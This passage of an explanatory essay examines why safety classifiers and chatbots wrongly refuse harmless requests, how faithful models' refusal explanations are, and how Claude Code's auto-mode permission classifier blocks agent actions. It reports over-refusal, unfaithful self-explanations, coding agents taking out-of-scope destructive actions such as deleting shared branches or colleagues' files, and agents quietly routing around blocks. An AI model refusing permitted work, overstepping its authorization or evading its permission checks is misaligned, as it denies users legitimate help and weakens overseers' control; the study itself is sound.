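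Another experiment by Nguyen and colleagues is more relevant to wrongful blocks. They trained a classifier on film reviews with the labels swapped, so it labeled good reviews as bad and was right only 17 percent of the time. They told the language model about the swap and asked for edits as before. Llama-3.1's success rate fell by 66 percentage points, to 28 percent, with the list of important words, and by 23 points, to 76 percent, with checked candidates. The language model had mostly used its own criteria for a positive review, and its edits had worked on the accurate classifier because that classifier's labels matched those criteria.

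In a wrongful block, the classifier and the language model disagree about whether the prompt is harmful. A language model with ordinary knowledge of programming already classifies "How do I kill a Python process?" as harmless, so it has no obvious reason to change "kill". An administrator who uses a language model to diagnose wrongful blocks should therefore rerun the classifier on every edit the model suggests.

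### Guardrails that cite their evidence

Some recent guardrails return both a decision and the words behind it. In *A Lightweight Explainable Guardrail for Prompt Safety*, Islam and Surdeanu (2026) trained a small model called LEG to classify each prompt and mark its unsafe words. To label the words for training, they asked GPT-4o-mini two leading questions about each prompt, why it is safe and why it is unsafe. They used the answers only if both reached the correct verdict, and kept only the words that both answers listed. For "Tell me how to hack into an account and steal personal data", they kept "hack" and "steal personal data" but dropped "account".

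LEG matched these labels much better than LIME and SHAP, two established methods that explain an existing classifier by removing words from its input. On one dataset, LEG's F1 score, which combines the share of unsafe words found with the share of marked words that are correct, was 80 percent, compared with 46 percent for SHAP and 32 percent for LIME. But this comparison measures agreement with GPT-4o-mini about which words are unsafe, so a method would lose points for correctly reporting that a classifier had relied on an innocent word.

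Islam, Alam and Surdeanu (2026) next built ARBITER, a larger guardrail described in *A Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning Framework for LLM Guardrails*. ARBITER writes the strongest case that the prompt is safe, then the strongest case that it is unsafe, and then briefly contrasts the two. It then gives a label and, if the label is "unsafe", quotes the exact phrases from the prompt that it identifies as the reason.

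Islam and colleagues tested whether these phrases were faithful by deleting them and running ARBITER again. Their measure, comprehensiveness, is the average of *pᵢ* − *pᵢ′* over all prompts, where *pᵢ* is the probability of "unsafe" for prompt *i* and *pᵢ′* is the probability after the deletion. The table shows the average probabilities for three versions of ARBITER, each tested on the kind of data it was trained on.

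| Dataset | Original prompt | First phrase deleted | All phrases deleted |
|---|---|---|---|
| AEGIS2.0 | 0.99 | 0.54 | 0.19 |
| WildGuardMix | 0.99 | 0.88 | 0.56 |
| ToxicChat | 0.99 | 0.64 | 0.43 |

The drops are large, so the phrases clearly matter to the decision. On WildGuardMix, however, the average stayed above one half even with every cited phrase removed, so removing them can't have reversed every decision.

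The test also covers only harmful prompts that ARBITER correctly flagged. Deleting "kill a person" from such a prompt usually removes the harm, which should make any accurate classifier less confident. The test therefore can't easily distinguish phrases that produced the decision from phrases that are simply harmful. Running it on wrongful blocks would separate the two, because the cited phrase in those cases is harmless, but Islam and colleagues did not do this. They also did not compare the drops in confidence with those from deleting other words.

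ARBITER's written reasoning may be a less reliable guide than its phrases. Two people read the reasoning for 200 prompts and found that its comparison agreed with the final label about 85 percent of the time. A chatbot's account of its own refusal raises similar doubts. When ARBITER allows a prompt, its evidence field contains only the words "safe prompt", so an administrator has no evidence to examine if the prompt was harmful.

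### Test sets of near-identical prompts

An administrator who suspects that a classifier reacts to individual words can test it on pairs of prompts that share those words but deserve opposite decisions. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), a technical report on Astroware AI's guardrail, traces the idea to two papers from 2020. Kaushik and colleagues edited documents just enough to reverse the correct label, and found that classifiers trained on the originals failed on the edited versions. Gardner and colleagues extended the method to other tasks and called the results contrast sets.

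XSTest, published in 2024, applied the idea to safety. It contains 250 safe prompts with alarming words, such as "how to kill a Python process", and 200 unsafe prompts for contrast. The unsafe prompts are needed because a classifier that allowed everything would get a perfect score on the safe ones.

ARBITER wrongly flagged 4.8 percent of the safe prompts in XSTest and missed 3.0 percent of the unsafe ones. Its successor, described in *Efficient Safety Guardrails through Latent Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning with On-Demand Trace Reconstruction* (2026), lowered the false positive rate to 4.0 percent. The successor's F1 score of 95.26 percent implies that it missed nine unsafe prompts (4.5 percent), where ARBITER missed six. It therefore blocked two fewer safe prompts but allowed three more unsafe ones. These numbers are too small to prove a real difference, but a lower false positive rate should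 not count as a repair until someone has also checked the false negative rate.

Good results on XSTest don't guarantee good results elsewhere. The same version of ARBITER flagged 38.5 percent of the safe prompts in AEGIS2.0, a more general dataset, and missed 7.8 percent of the harmful ones.

Later test sets cover other shortcuts. One of them, NotInject, consists of harmless prompts with words typical of prompt injection, which is text meant to make a model disregard its instructions. According to *Safety Reconstructed* (2026), the guardrail Granite flagged 1.8 percent of these prompts when they contained one such word and 10.6 percent when they contained three. A steady rise like this is better evidence of a shortcut than a single prompt whose verdict flips. Google's guardrail ShieldGemma flagged none of the NotInject prompts. Yet *TRACE* (2026), which compares 18 guardrails on a different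 benchmark, places the ShieldGemma models among those that wrongly block far more often than they miss harm.

Many wrongful blocks involve no alarming word. In *Probing Association Biases in LLM Moderation Over-Sensitivity* (2025), about half of the harmless comments that GPT-4o wrongly judged toxic contained no offensive term. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026) suggests a reason, based on models trained to refuse harmful requests. The wording left after the openly harmful words are removed from such a request can still act as a cue for refusal, because the model saw it so often in harmful examples. If many of those examples began with "Write a step-by-step guide to", for instance, the model might refuse a harmless request for a guide. Neither XSTest nor a search limited to alarming words would reveal this cue.

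### Retraining on contrast pairs

Once the search has identified "kill", the useful additions to the training data are the blocked prompt, labeled "safe", and a harmful prompt in almost the same words, such as "How do I kill a person?", labeled "unsafe". Adding "How do I stop a Python process?" as a safe example would achieve little, because the classifier already allows it. That prompt is a counterfactual, which only has to change the classifier's decision. The two prompts in a contrast pair must have different *correct* decisions, and someone has to supply these because the search can't determine them.

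Nguyen and colleagues retrained classifiers on their edited texts. Most of the edits had changed the text's meaning, for example from "bad movie" to "great movie". Training on the best edits raised accuracy from 50 to 65 percent on sentence pairs that people had written to be difficult, while training on edits by people raised it to 71 percent. Accuracy on film reviews rose by at most a few points.

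*PIDS-Bench* (2026) reports an attempt to reduce wrongful flags by prompt-injection detectors. The researchers concluded that the detectors overreacted to security-related language in harmless prompts, so they added 419 such prompts to the training data and retrained the detectors. On similar prompts from the same curated collection, one detector's false positive rate fell from 48.1 to 0.1 percent. But the problem largely remained on 872 harmless prompts from outside sources, which are closer to real traffic. Increasing the added examples from 100 to 419 did not bring the false positive rate on these outside prompts any closer to the 10 percent target. The detectors had apparently learned to recognize the style of the added prompts.

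Figures for harmless prompts also don't show whether a classifier still blocks harmful ones, which matters because retraining on safe examples alone can teach it to let more through. To prevent this, HaloGuard's designers included both harmful and harmless prompts in its training data. They divided harmful requests into narrow subcategories and wrote a harmless counterpart for each, with the same topic and vocabulary but a legitimate purpose. The counterpart to a request about committing arson, for instance, might ask how fire investigators detect an accelerant. They also kept each pair together when splitting the data into training and test sets, so that the model couldn't train on one half of a pair and then merely recognize the topic of the other.

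The smaller HaloGuard model had a false positive rate of 4.3 percent and a false negative rate of 9.5 percent across seven benchmarks. Its designers reviewed 1,420 of the errors from their benchmark runs against their own written policy. They judged that 77 percent of the apparent false negatives were harmless prompts that the benchmarks had mislabeled, but that 97 percent of the false positives were real errors. After correcting the labels, they put the rates at 3.2 and 3.1 percent. The company had an interest in the result because it was grading its own model by its own policy, though it conceded nearly all the false positives. The report has no results for the model without the paired prompts, so it doesn't show how much the pairs contributed.

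The clearest diagnosis by HaloGuard's designers was that an early version had learned to treat non-Latin script as a sign of danger. It had been trained on translations of harmful prompts but not harmless ones, and it flagged the Chinese for "the weather is nice today" with near certainty. Adding translations of harmless prompts reduced the problem but didn't solve it. In the designers' multilingual test, the smaller model still flagged 68.5 percent of safe prompts in Indic languages, such as Hindi and Tamil, while missing only 5.8 percent of harmful ones.

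Retraining can also replace one shortcut with another. *The Autonomy Tax* (2026) examines language models trained to resist prompt injection, including one trained on pairs in which harmless security documentation counted as safe. That model then followed instructions to "override timeout settings", but refused guidance on how to "bypass certificate validation in development environments". It had learned to react to a suspicious word combined with security vocabulary, which is a narrower shortcut than reacting to the word alone but still not an understanding of the request.

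Retraining a guardrail to catch harmful requests it missed can make it flag harmless prompts that contain words like "kill". *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* (2026) describes a guardrail that was retrained to catch harmful requests in indirect wording. At first, only the harmful training examples were indirect, so the guardrail learned to treat indirect wording as a sign of harm. Adding indirect harmless examples corrected that. But the retrained guardrail flagged 9 percent of harmless prompts like "how do I kill a Python process", up from 0.4 percent before retraining. This happened because none of the harmless training examples contained such words.

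## Asking a language model why it refused

Suppose the classifier now lets "How do I kill a Python process?" through, but the chatbot itself replies that it can't help with violence. The programmer can ask why, and this time the model that made the decision also writes the explanation, which will probably be clear and polite.

Before asking, the programmer should find out whether the model was what refused. In a learned refusal, the model writes the refusal itself because its developers trained it to refuse harmful requests. In a filter block, a separate classifier stops the request, and a chatbot without access to the classifier can only guess why the request was stopped.

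The form of the reply sometimes shows whether the model refused or a safety filter blocked the request. In *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026), a study of how models respond to harmful requests, models wrote a message that did not comply in 77 percent of cases. In another 2 percent, the service returned an error message, which indicated that a filter had blocked the request. Refusal rates alone don't reveal the difference. *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (2025) reported a much higher refusal rate for Claude 4 Opus on biology questions and attributed it to separate classifiers. Correcting those blocks would require changing the classifiers rather than retraining the chatbot.

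### Why a fluent reason may not be the cause

About 70 percent of the refusals in *You Shouldn't Have Asked* came with an ethical reason, 6 percent cited a policy, 1 percent cited a lack of ability, and 23 percent gave no reason. An ethical reason sounds appropriate after almost any refusal, whatever caused it. *Blind Refusal* (2026) notes that models refuse harmless requests that resemble harmful ones. The word "kill" may therefore have caused the refusal of the Python question, even if the chatbot explains it with a principle about violence.

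Another reason for doubt is that a model may write its explanation after it has decided whether to refuse. Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi (2025), in *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?*, point out that a chat model without written reasoning must make this decision before its first word, which is often "Sorry" or "Sure". Reasoning models write out their thinking before they answer. Yamaguchi and colleagues had four such models write several lines of reasoning for each prompt, and then several answers for each line of reasoning. The answers varied much less when the reasoning stayed the same, so the reasoning does influence whether these models refuse. That makes it better evidence than an explanation written afterward, though it can still omit part of the cause.

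A model can also give a reason for a choice that had none because it was made at random. *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers selected a choice by random sampling, added it to the conversation, and asked the model to explain it. The model's explanations fitted whichever choice had been selected. When the researchers had supplied both a choice and a reason beforehand, the model gave the supplied reason.

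Self-criticism does not show that a model's explanation is accurate. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) tested whether six models could tell which text a teenager had written, then revealed the answer and asked them to explain their reasoning. DeepSeek V4 opened 108 of its 114 explanations by thanking the user, and mentioned stereotyping in 68. The researchers concluded that such explanations are better read as plausible text than as a record of how the model reached its judgment.

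### A test anyone can run

Someone without access to a model's internals can still check whether its explanation predicts what it does:

1. Submit the original request many times, each time in a new conversation, and count the refusals.
2. In a conversation where the model refused, ask for the smallest change to the request that would have led it to answer. The change must keep the purpose of the request. Also ask how often it would refuse the changed request.
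3. Submit the changed request many times, again in new conversations, and compare the observed refusal rate with the prediction.
4. Do the same with a control, which is an irrelevant change of about the same length.

The following example uses invented numbers. A chatbot refuses the Python question and explains that it could not tell whether the user had a legitimate purpose. It proposes adding "I administer this server" and predicts that it would then refuse 10 percent of the time. The programmer also tries her own change, replacing "kill" with "stop".

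| Request (invented numbers) | Predicted refusal rate | Refusals in 50 runs | Observed refusal rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | none given | 41 | 82% |
| Adds "I administer this server" | 10% | 38 | 76% |
| Adds "I have a new keyboard" (control) | none given | 40 | 80% |
| Replaces "kill" with "stop" | none given | 2 | 4% |

The prediction is wrong by 66 percentage points. A drop of three refusals in 50 could easily be due to chance, and the sentence about the keyboard reduced refusals almost as much. An administrator who believed the explanation might build a way for users to prove their occupation, even though the model was reacting to one word.

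If the proposed change had worked, the programmer would have a way to get past the refusal, but the stated reason could still be wrong. The word "server" might have helped by making the computing sense of "kill" clearer, regardless of the user's job. A second control, such as "I once broke a server", would help separate these explanations.

The number of runs the test needs depends on how much a model's verdicts vary. In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2025) ran 876 harmful prompts through four small models, using 20 combinations of random seed and temperature (a setting that controls how much the output varies). Depending on the model, 18 to 28 percent of the prompts received different verdicts in different runs. Even at temperature zero, 5 to 12 percent did, though some of those differences came from the model that judged the replies.

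Larsen recommends ten runs to find the usual verdict when the temperature varies, but measuring the refusal rate takes more runs. Eight refusals in ten runs are compatible with a true rate of about 49 to 94 percent, and 38 refusals in 50 runs with a true rate of about 63 to 86 percent.

Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, use the same approach to investigate other unexpected behavior. In one case, Gemma-3-27B misstated the range of a random-number function in 26 of 30 responses. The function's parameters were misleadingly named "max" and "min". After the researchers renamed them "a" and "b", the mistake appeared in only 1 of 30.

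The control is necessary because a change can have an effect unrelated to its content. In *Does a model's stated reason for rejecting a candidate do any work?*, Rastogi (2026) asked models to choose among several candidates, such as films, and to name a fact missing from a rejected candidate's profile. Rastogi then added either a sentence supplying that fact or an irrelevant sentence of similar length. In one group of three models, the missing fact moved the choice toward the rejected candidate more often than the irrelevant sentence did. A second group showed no clear difference. In a version with six candidates, the irrelevant sentence had more effect in the profile the model had criticized than in one it had not mentioned. Without the control, that effect could have been mistaken for evidence that the stated reason was true.

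### Changes that work and changes that are small

Researchers call the changed request in this test a self-generated counterfactual. It is valid if it changes the model's decision in a new conversation, and minimal if no smaller change to the request would also change it. Most studies of these counterfactuals concern decisions other than refusals.

Dehghanighobadi, Fischer and Zafar (2025), in *Can LLMs Explain Themselves Counterfactually?*, tested seven models on six datasets. On short film reviews, five of the seven produced valid counterfactuals more than 90 percent of the time. On school mathematics problems, most did so less than 10 percent of the time. For example, Llama-3.1-70B had to revise one problem so that its answer would be 25. The correct answer to the revised problem was 22, and the model answered 26. Producing an exact answer is much harder than reversing a decision between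 two options, so the film reviews are the closer comparison with refusals.

The same study shows why the test should be run in a new conversation. When the original answer and the instruction to change it stayed in the conversation, Gemma-2-27B's validity on the mathematics problems rose from 6 to 85 percent. The earlier text contained the target answer, so the model's agreement with it was poor evidence of how it would answer the problem without that text.

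A valid counterfactual may still explain very little. In *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries*, Mayne, Kearns and colleagues (2025) gave seven models simple prediction tasks with two to four facts each, such as predicting from a person's age and education whether they earn over $50,000. They ran every combination of facts through each model to find exactly where its decision changed.

When researchers asked the models for a counterfactual without further conditions, the models usually gave a valid one, but it changed far more than necessary. In 46 percent of cases, OpenAI's o3 chose the largest house the task allowed when asked what would make it price a house above $1.5 million. This is like a chatbot refusing a programmer's question and explaining that it would have answered one about gardening.

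When Mayne and colleagues asked for the smallest change, the models tended to change too little. Average validity on the income task fell from 97 to 36 percent. No model found an exact minimal change more than 32 percent of the time on any task. Random variation explains little of this, because 91 percent of Llama 3.3 70B's failed changes on the income task still failed under all 50 rewordings of the prompt. The researchers found no explicit attempt by DeepSeek-R1 70B to predict its own behavior in 30 samples of its reasoning. Telling the model to do so raised its validity on the house-price task only from 21 to 23 percent.

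Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs*, found more favorable results for large models. They asked ten open models to make minimal changes to film reviews and to passages from a task that tests whether one sentence follows from another. The share of changes that reversed the model's own decision ranged from 3 to 96.5 percent and rose by about 12 percentage points with each doubling of model size. Their smallest models had 1 to 3 billion parameters. Mayne and colleagues, whose smallest model had 27 billion, found no clear link between success and general ability, so size may matter mainly among small models.

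The tasks also differ in whether general knowledge is enough to do them. It is enough to reverse the sentiment of a film review, but not to find the exact age at which a particular model changes its income prediction. Nor is it enough to explain a wrongful refusal, for the same reason that it isn't enough to explain a classifier's wrongful blocks.

Kalyvas and colleagues also asked models to list the words behind their decision and then change only those. The changes became smaller and more often fell on words that human annotators had marked as important, but they did not reliably reverse more decisions. For the 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on film reviews, the share of changes on marked words rose from 43 to 60 percent. The share of decisions reversed fell from 92 to 82 percent, so the explanations were less accurate about the model even though they looked more sensible to people.

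### How much an explanation helps prediction

Mayne also co-led a study with a more positive result, Mayne, Kang and colleagues' *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026). It measures whether an explanation helps an observer predict the model's decisions on similar inputs. The observer, here another language model, sees a question and the model's answer, and predicts the answer to a slightly different question. It does this once without the explanation and once with it. If *A₀* is its accuracy without the explanation and *A₁* its accuracy with it, then:

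- simulatability gain = *A₁* − *A₀*
- normalized simulatability gain = (*A₁* − *A₀*) / (1 − *A₀*)

The normalized version divides the gain by the largest possible gain. If explanations raised accuracy from 70 to 79 percent, the gain would be 9 percentage points out of a possible 30, or 30 percent.

The researchers tested 18 models on 7,000 pairs of questions about health, business and ethics, with five models as observers. Every model's explanations helped, with gains of 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points and normalized gains of 11 to 37 percent.

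However, 5 to 15 percent of explanations were "egregiously" misleading, meaning that all five observers made the wrong prediction after reading them. In one moral dilemma, GPT-5.2 had to choose between driving straight, which would kill four men, and swerving, which would kill four women. It drove straight, citing a principle of not taking active measures, but swerved when the researchers swapped the men and women.

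The 2025 and 2026 studies are compatible because they measure different things. Suppose a model classifies a 45-year-old as free of heart disease and its explanation cites his age. An observer could correctly predict a different classification for a similar 70-year-old. But if the model's counterfactual gives 50 as the age at which the classification changes, and it actually changes at 58, the counterfactual is invalid. The 2026 study grouped ages into ranges, so its explanations could help observers make predictions without identifying the exact age.

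An explanation can also be useful without coming from self-knowledge. When the researchers replaced each explanation with one from a different model that had given the same answer, the normalized gain fell by only 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points, from 30 to 36 percent. The other models' explanations therefore provided about nine-tenths of the benefit. The remaining difference suggests some self-knowledge, but Mayne, Kang and colleagues note in a summary of the paper that models may just have learned facts about themselves during training.

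Nguyen, Ravfogel and Ranganath (2026), in *What LLMs explain is not what they believe*, also found that models' explanations contain some information, but generally not enough to account for their outputs. Hase and Potts (2026), in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, trained models to write reasoning that helps an observer predict their answers. The training raised the observer's accuracy by 35 percentage points at judging whether a planted hint had influenced the answer, but by only 2 points at predicting the effect of more general changes to the question.

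The averages in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* are probably higher than they would be for refusals. The normalized gain was only 6 percent on the moral dilemmas, compared with 43 percent on a diabetes task. An explanation based on common sense will also predict sensible refusals better than mistaken ones, and the mistaken ones are those an administrator most needs to understand.

### Tests on refusals themselves

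Gondil (2026), in *Do Language Models Know When They'll Refuse?*, asked four models to predict whether they would refuse a request, then gave them the request in a new conversation. The 300 requests ranged from clearly safe to clearly harmful, and each had three phrasings. The last two columns cover requests that a model refused in some phrasings but not others.

| Model | Correct predictions, all requests | Requests it usually answered | Requests it usually refused |
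|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 95.7% | 77.8% | 78.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 93.0% | 75.0% | 75.0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 88.9% | 66.0% | 69.1% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 80.0% | 55.6% | 66.7% |

The high overall scores come mostly from easy cases. If a model refuses one phrasing in three, always predicting that it will answer is right 67 percent of the time. On the mixed requests, the Claude models did somewhat better than that, GPT-5.2 about the same, and Llama no better or worse. Confidence ratings were not always a useful warning of errors. GPT-5.2 gave its highest rating to 80 percent of its wrong predictions.

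Measured accuracy also depends on how a refusal is defined, because models often decline part of a request and answer the rest. When Gondil counted only full refusals, accuracy for the Claude and GPT models changed by 15 to 32 percentage points. Anyone running the test should therefore define a refusal before asking for a prediction.

Mittal (2026), in *Do LLMs Follow Their Own Rules?*, asked four models to state their rules for 45 categories of harmful request, and compared those rules with the models' behavior. On average, o4-mini's behavior matched its stated rule in 80 percent of cases, GPT-4.1's in 55 percent, DeepSeek-V3.1's in 29 percent and Llama-3.3-70B's in 25 percent. But o4-mini's score excludes the 29 percent of categories for which it gave no testable rule.

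Most mismatches occurred when a model said it always refused a category of request and then complied with one. All 14,072 mismatches came from a set of harmful prompts and their rewordings, so the study is good evidence that a model's stated rules can hide a guardrail that is too narrow. It provides little evidence about wrongful refusals, because the harmless prompts produced no recorded mismatches even though the models refused many of them.

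Both studies test whether a model can predict its refusals or state its rules, but neither examines which change to a refused request would have led to an answer. *Introspective Coupling* (2026) comes closer by training a model to explain how its refusals depend on the system prompt, the developer's standing instructions. One prompt described an after-school homework program for children, and another described a sex-education teacher preparing materials for adults. Changes that turned an answer into a refusal were so rare in the training data that the model never learned to predict them. When a model wrongly answers a harmful request, an administrator would need to know what change would have made it refuse.

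## Telling a coding agent why its action was blocked

In the cases so far, a person read the explanation and decided how to respond. A coding agent, a language model that edits files and runs commands to complete a programming task, can act on an explanation within seconds. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, originally asked users to approve each command or file change. Users approved 93 percent of these requests, and the company worried that many had stopped reading them closely. In auto mode, a classifier, also a language model, makes these decisions instead. According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), auto mode had become the default for interactive sessions on every plan by November 2026.

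### From command to denial

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives an example adapted from the company's incident log. A user asked the agent to "clean up old branches", meaning parallel versions of a project's code. The agent listed the branches on the shared server, picked out those whose names fitted a pattern, and issued a command to delete them. The user may have meant only the branches on their own computer. In auto mode, the command would go through four steps:

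1. **Allow rules.** Some actions run without review, such as reading files and making routine edits inside the project. Users can add allow rules of their own, but auto mode suspends any that are broad enough to permit arbitrary code. No allow rule covers this deletion, so it goes to the classifier.
2. **Fast stage.** The classifier gives a one-word answer on whether to block, with instructions to err on the side of blocking. If it answers "no", the command runs. Here it answers "yes".
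3. **Reasoning stage.** The same model reads the same input again, but this time reasons before it decides. It compares the action with the block rules, then with the exceptions, and then with what the user asked for. Deleting shared branches is destructive and the request was vague, so it blocks the command.
4. **Denial.** Instead of the command's output, the agent receives the reason for the block and an instruction to find a safer path rather than work around it. The agent could, for instance, show the user the list of branches and ask which ones to delete.

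After three consecutive denials, or 20 in one session, Claude Code stops the agent and brings in the user. If no user is present, it ends the process.

The classifier reads the user's messages and the agent's commands, but not the agent's comments or the output of earlier commands. Anthropic removed the comments so that the agent could not argue for its own actions, and removed the output because an attacker may have planted instructions in it.

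The user sees a shorter notice with the name of the matching rule in brackets, such as [Production Deploy], and can look up the rule's full wording. The notice resembles a trace and has the same limits, but the rules are written in ordinary prose and interpreted by a language model. The longer reason is also generated text, so it may be no more faithful than a chatbot's explanation of its own refusal.

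Claude Code also blocks an action when the classifier returns no usable answer, and it states this in the message. The user then has no rule to correct.

### How often the classifier is wrong

Anthropic measured the errors on three sets of actions. One set, the "overeager" actions, came from real sessions in which the agent tried to help but went beyond what the user had authorized.

| Test set | Actions | Error measured | After fast stage | After both stages |
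|---|---|---|---|---|
| Employees' ordinary work | 10,000 | False positives | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Real overeager actions | 52 | False negatives | 6.6% | 17% |
| Synthetic attempts to leak data | 1,000 | False negatives | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The reasoning stage reduces wrongful blocks from about 850 in 10,000 to about 40, but it also releases some dangerous actions that the fast stage had caught. The 17 percent is about nine actions out of 52, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from roughly 9 to 30 percent. The set also includes only actions that an employee denied or someone flagged later, so it leaves out any that nobody noticed.

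Even with a false positive rate of 0.4 percent, a session with 100 harmless actions has about a one-in-three chance of at least one wrongful block if errors are independent. Anthropic therefore lets the agent continue after a denial, so a wrongful block usually leads to one retry instead of ending the session. Vorwerck (2026) reports in *Running auto mode in production* that about 10 percent of one team's session transcripts at the software company Gusto included a denial, but doesn't say how many of those denials were mistakes. One Gusto engineer said that when auto mode stopped him, it "made sense and explained why". His comment appeared on Anthropic's blog, so it's weak evidence that the explanations help.

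Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) compares auto mode's classifier with human approvers. The company hired 1,053 paid testers for a coding study without telling them which behavior it was measuring. Partway through each session, one approval request showed a clearly dangerous command. The testers blocked 143 of these commands (13.6 percent), while auto mode blocked 937 (89 percent). Auto mode blocked 800 that the testers approved, the testers blocked 6 that auto mode allowed, and neither blocked the remaining 110. The testers' block rate fell from about 17 percent early in a session to about 5 percent after 50 or more requests.

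The difference is far too large to be chance, but the testers were not working on their own projects and had less to lose from a bad command. The test also favored the classifier, because catching clearly dangerous commands is not its main weakness. The post gives no false positive rates from this experiment for the testers or auto mode.

In a separate test, the safety company Apollo Research inserted synthetic attacks into real coding sessions. Anthropic then strengthened the classifier, mainly by giving it more information about its surroundings, such as whether a repository (a project's store of code) is public. The miss rate fell from 12 to 7 percent. On attacks Anthropic had never seen, the new version caught about half of those the old one missed, but missed about 2 percent of those the old one caught.

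Results are much worse when requests are deliberately vague. *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested Claude Code on 128 tasks in which the user's goal was clear but the limits were not. The agent took 253 actions that would change something, and the classifier evaluated 160 of them. It allowed 70.3 percent of the actions it should have blocked and blocked 31.9 percent of those it should have allowed. Ji and colleagues point out that this doesn't contradict Anthropic's figures, because they made the test tasks ambiguous on purpose and most everyday work isn't ambiguous.

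### Weak evidence of consent

Anthropic examined the dangerous actions its classifier had allowed. In most cases the classifier had correctly identified the danger, such as a deletion or a force-push (which overwrites a project's shared history), but had wrongly concluded that the user consented to it. For example, when a user asked the agent to "clean up the PR" (a pull request, or proposed change to the code), the classifier took this as permission to force-push. In other cases, it treated the user's approval of an earlier, similar action as covering the new one.

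The classifier allowed the action rather than blocking it because it treated the user's words as an exception to a block rule that matched. The payroll gate, by contrast, lets a request through only if no deny rule matches. Since the classifier's block rule already matched, adding more block rules or training it more on dangerous commands would probably do little to prevent these misses.

Anthropic tried to fix the problem by rewording the classifier's instructions, but found no version whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks. Another of its experiments suggests why. When the classifier saw only the agent's commands and not the user's messages, it missed fewer dangerous actions but blocked actions that users had plainly requested. The classifier needs those messages to recognize real consent, so giving them less weight reduces one kind of error but increases the other.

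Anthropic's classifier no longer judges whether the user consented to the most serious category of action, sending code or secrets to outside parties. A "hard deny" rule now blocks these actions whatever the user has said. For other risky actions, Anthropic's current documentation requires the user to describe the exact action. For example, "force-push this branch" authorizes a force-push, but "clean up the repo" does not.

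In *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) traced many such errors to the user's request. They ran Ji and colleagues' 128 tasks on the coding agents Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and Qwen Code. In one task, the user asks the agent to delete old experiment files for a range of tickets. The agent is supposed to delete only the user's own files, but the request doesn't say so. The agent proposes deleting a colleague's files, and the permission checker approves.

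Of the 143 out-of-scope actions the agents proposed, 132 broke rules that appeared neither in the request nor in anything the agent had read. Yang and colleagues then added to each request a sentence stating the limits, such as whose files the agent could delete and in which part of the system. They ran the checkers again on the same recorded actions, without carrying the actions out.

| Checker | Out-of-scope actions allowed, original request | With scope stated | Authorized actions blocked, original request | With scope stated |
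|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 67% | 8% | 42% | 2% |
| Codex | 92% | 20–26% | 10% | 3% |
| Qwen Code | 80% | 20% | 29% | 2% |

Both kinds of error fell. Neither the reasoning stage nor rewording the instructions had reduced both. The Claude Code figures for out-of-scope actions come from only 24 actions, and its verdicts varied. It allowed 13, 10 and 16 of them in three rounds with the original requests, but the drop to 2 is still well outside that range.

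Using a stronger model as the checker didn't fix the problem. With Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Code allowed only 1 of the 24 out-of-scope actions, but Opus had refused all 197 requests that reached the reasoning stage, and Claude Code blocks an action when it gets no verdict. On a separate set of 224 authorized actions, wrongful blocks rose from 23 to 134.

More information alone did not help either. Yang and colleagues gave nine models the output of earlier commands and details such as the owner of each file. Across the models, the miss rate was about 59 percent with this information and 58 percent without it. Once the request stated the scope, the same information reduced misses from 9 to 1 percent. A colleague's ownership of a file is a reason to block its deletion only if a rule limits the agent to the user's own files.

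Codex had a different fault. When the scope was stated, it rated 76 of the 84 out-of-scope actions as poorly authorized but still approved 16 of them, usually because it expected little damage. Codex had already recognized the lack of consent, so the way it combines its ratings of authorization and expected damage needs to change.

The added sentences came from the benchmark's answer key, so they were complete and correct. Users who write their own may leave something out, and Yang and colleagues did not test partial or mistaken statements. When the agents repeated the full tasks with the scope stated, none of the 384 runs included an out-of-scope proposal. The statement had guided the agents, so the checker had no such proposals to block. In Claude Code, users can put lasting limits of this kind in a project's instruction file, which both the agent and the classifier read.

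### Declaring what the classifier should trust

Suppose an agent tries to save a test report to the team's cloud storage, and the classifier blocks the upload under [Data Exfiltration]. By default, only the project's folder and its connected remote repositories count as trusted, so the classifier treats the team's storage as an outside destination. The rule is sensible, but the classifier has no information that the storage belongs to the company.

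The user can supply that fact in the "environment" section of the auto mode settings. Entries are plain sentences, and Anthropic recommends describing the infrastructure as if to a new engineer. For example, the user might write that a named storage location belongs to the company and that agents may save reports there. The user can then print the rules in effect to confirm that the entry is active.

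The documentation also describes two other remedies. An allow rule is better if the user wants a command to run without review from now on. For a single action, the user can state their intention in the next message and let the agent retry. The agent may also have found another way to do the task by itself after the denial.

| Response to the block | What changes | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|
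| Agent tries a safer action | The action | This attempt |
| User confirms the action and the agent retries | The evidence of consent | This action |
| User declares the storage location as trusted | What the classifier treats as internal | Later sessions too |

Only the last of these is a repair. The first is recourse if the new action still achieves what the user wanted. For example, the agent may finish the task by saving the report on the user's computer instead, but the filter will still block the next agent that tries to upload a report.

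An overbroad guardrail can go unnoticed when an agent is good at working around blocks. A person who is wrongly blocked tends to complain, but if an agent finds another route, the user may never learn of the block. Claude Code partly addresses this by keeping a list of recent denials. After several blocks in a session with no environment entries, it also offers to draft some from the project's files and recent commands. According to the documentation, repeated denials for one destination are a sign that the classifier lacks context.

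The agent is not supposed to make the repair itself. One default rule blocks the agent from changing its own permission settings. The classifier also ignores auto mode settings stored in the project folder, because a downloaded project could otherwise add its own exceptions. This is stricter than the systems described earlier, in which language models redraft access policies.

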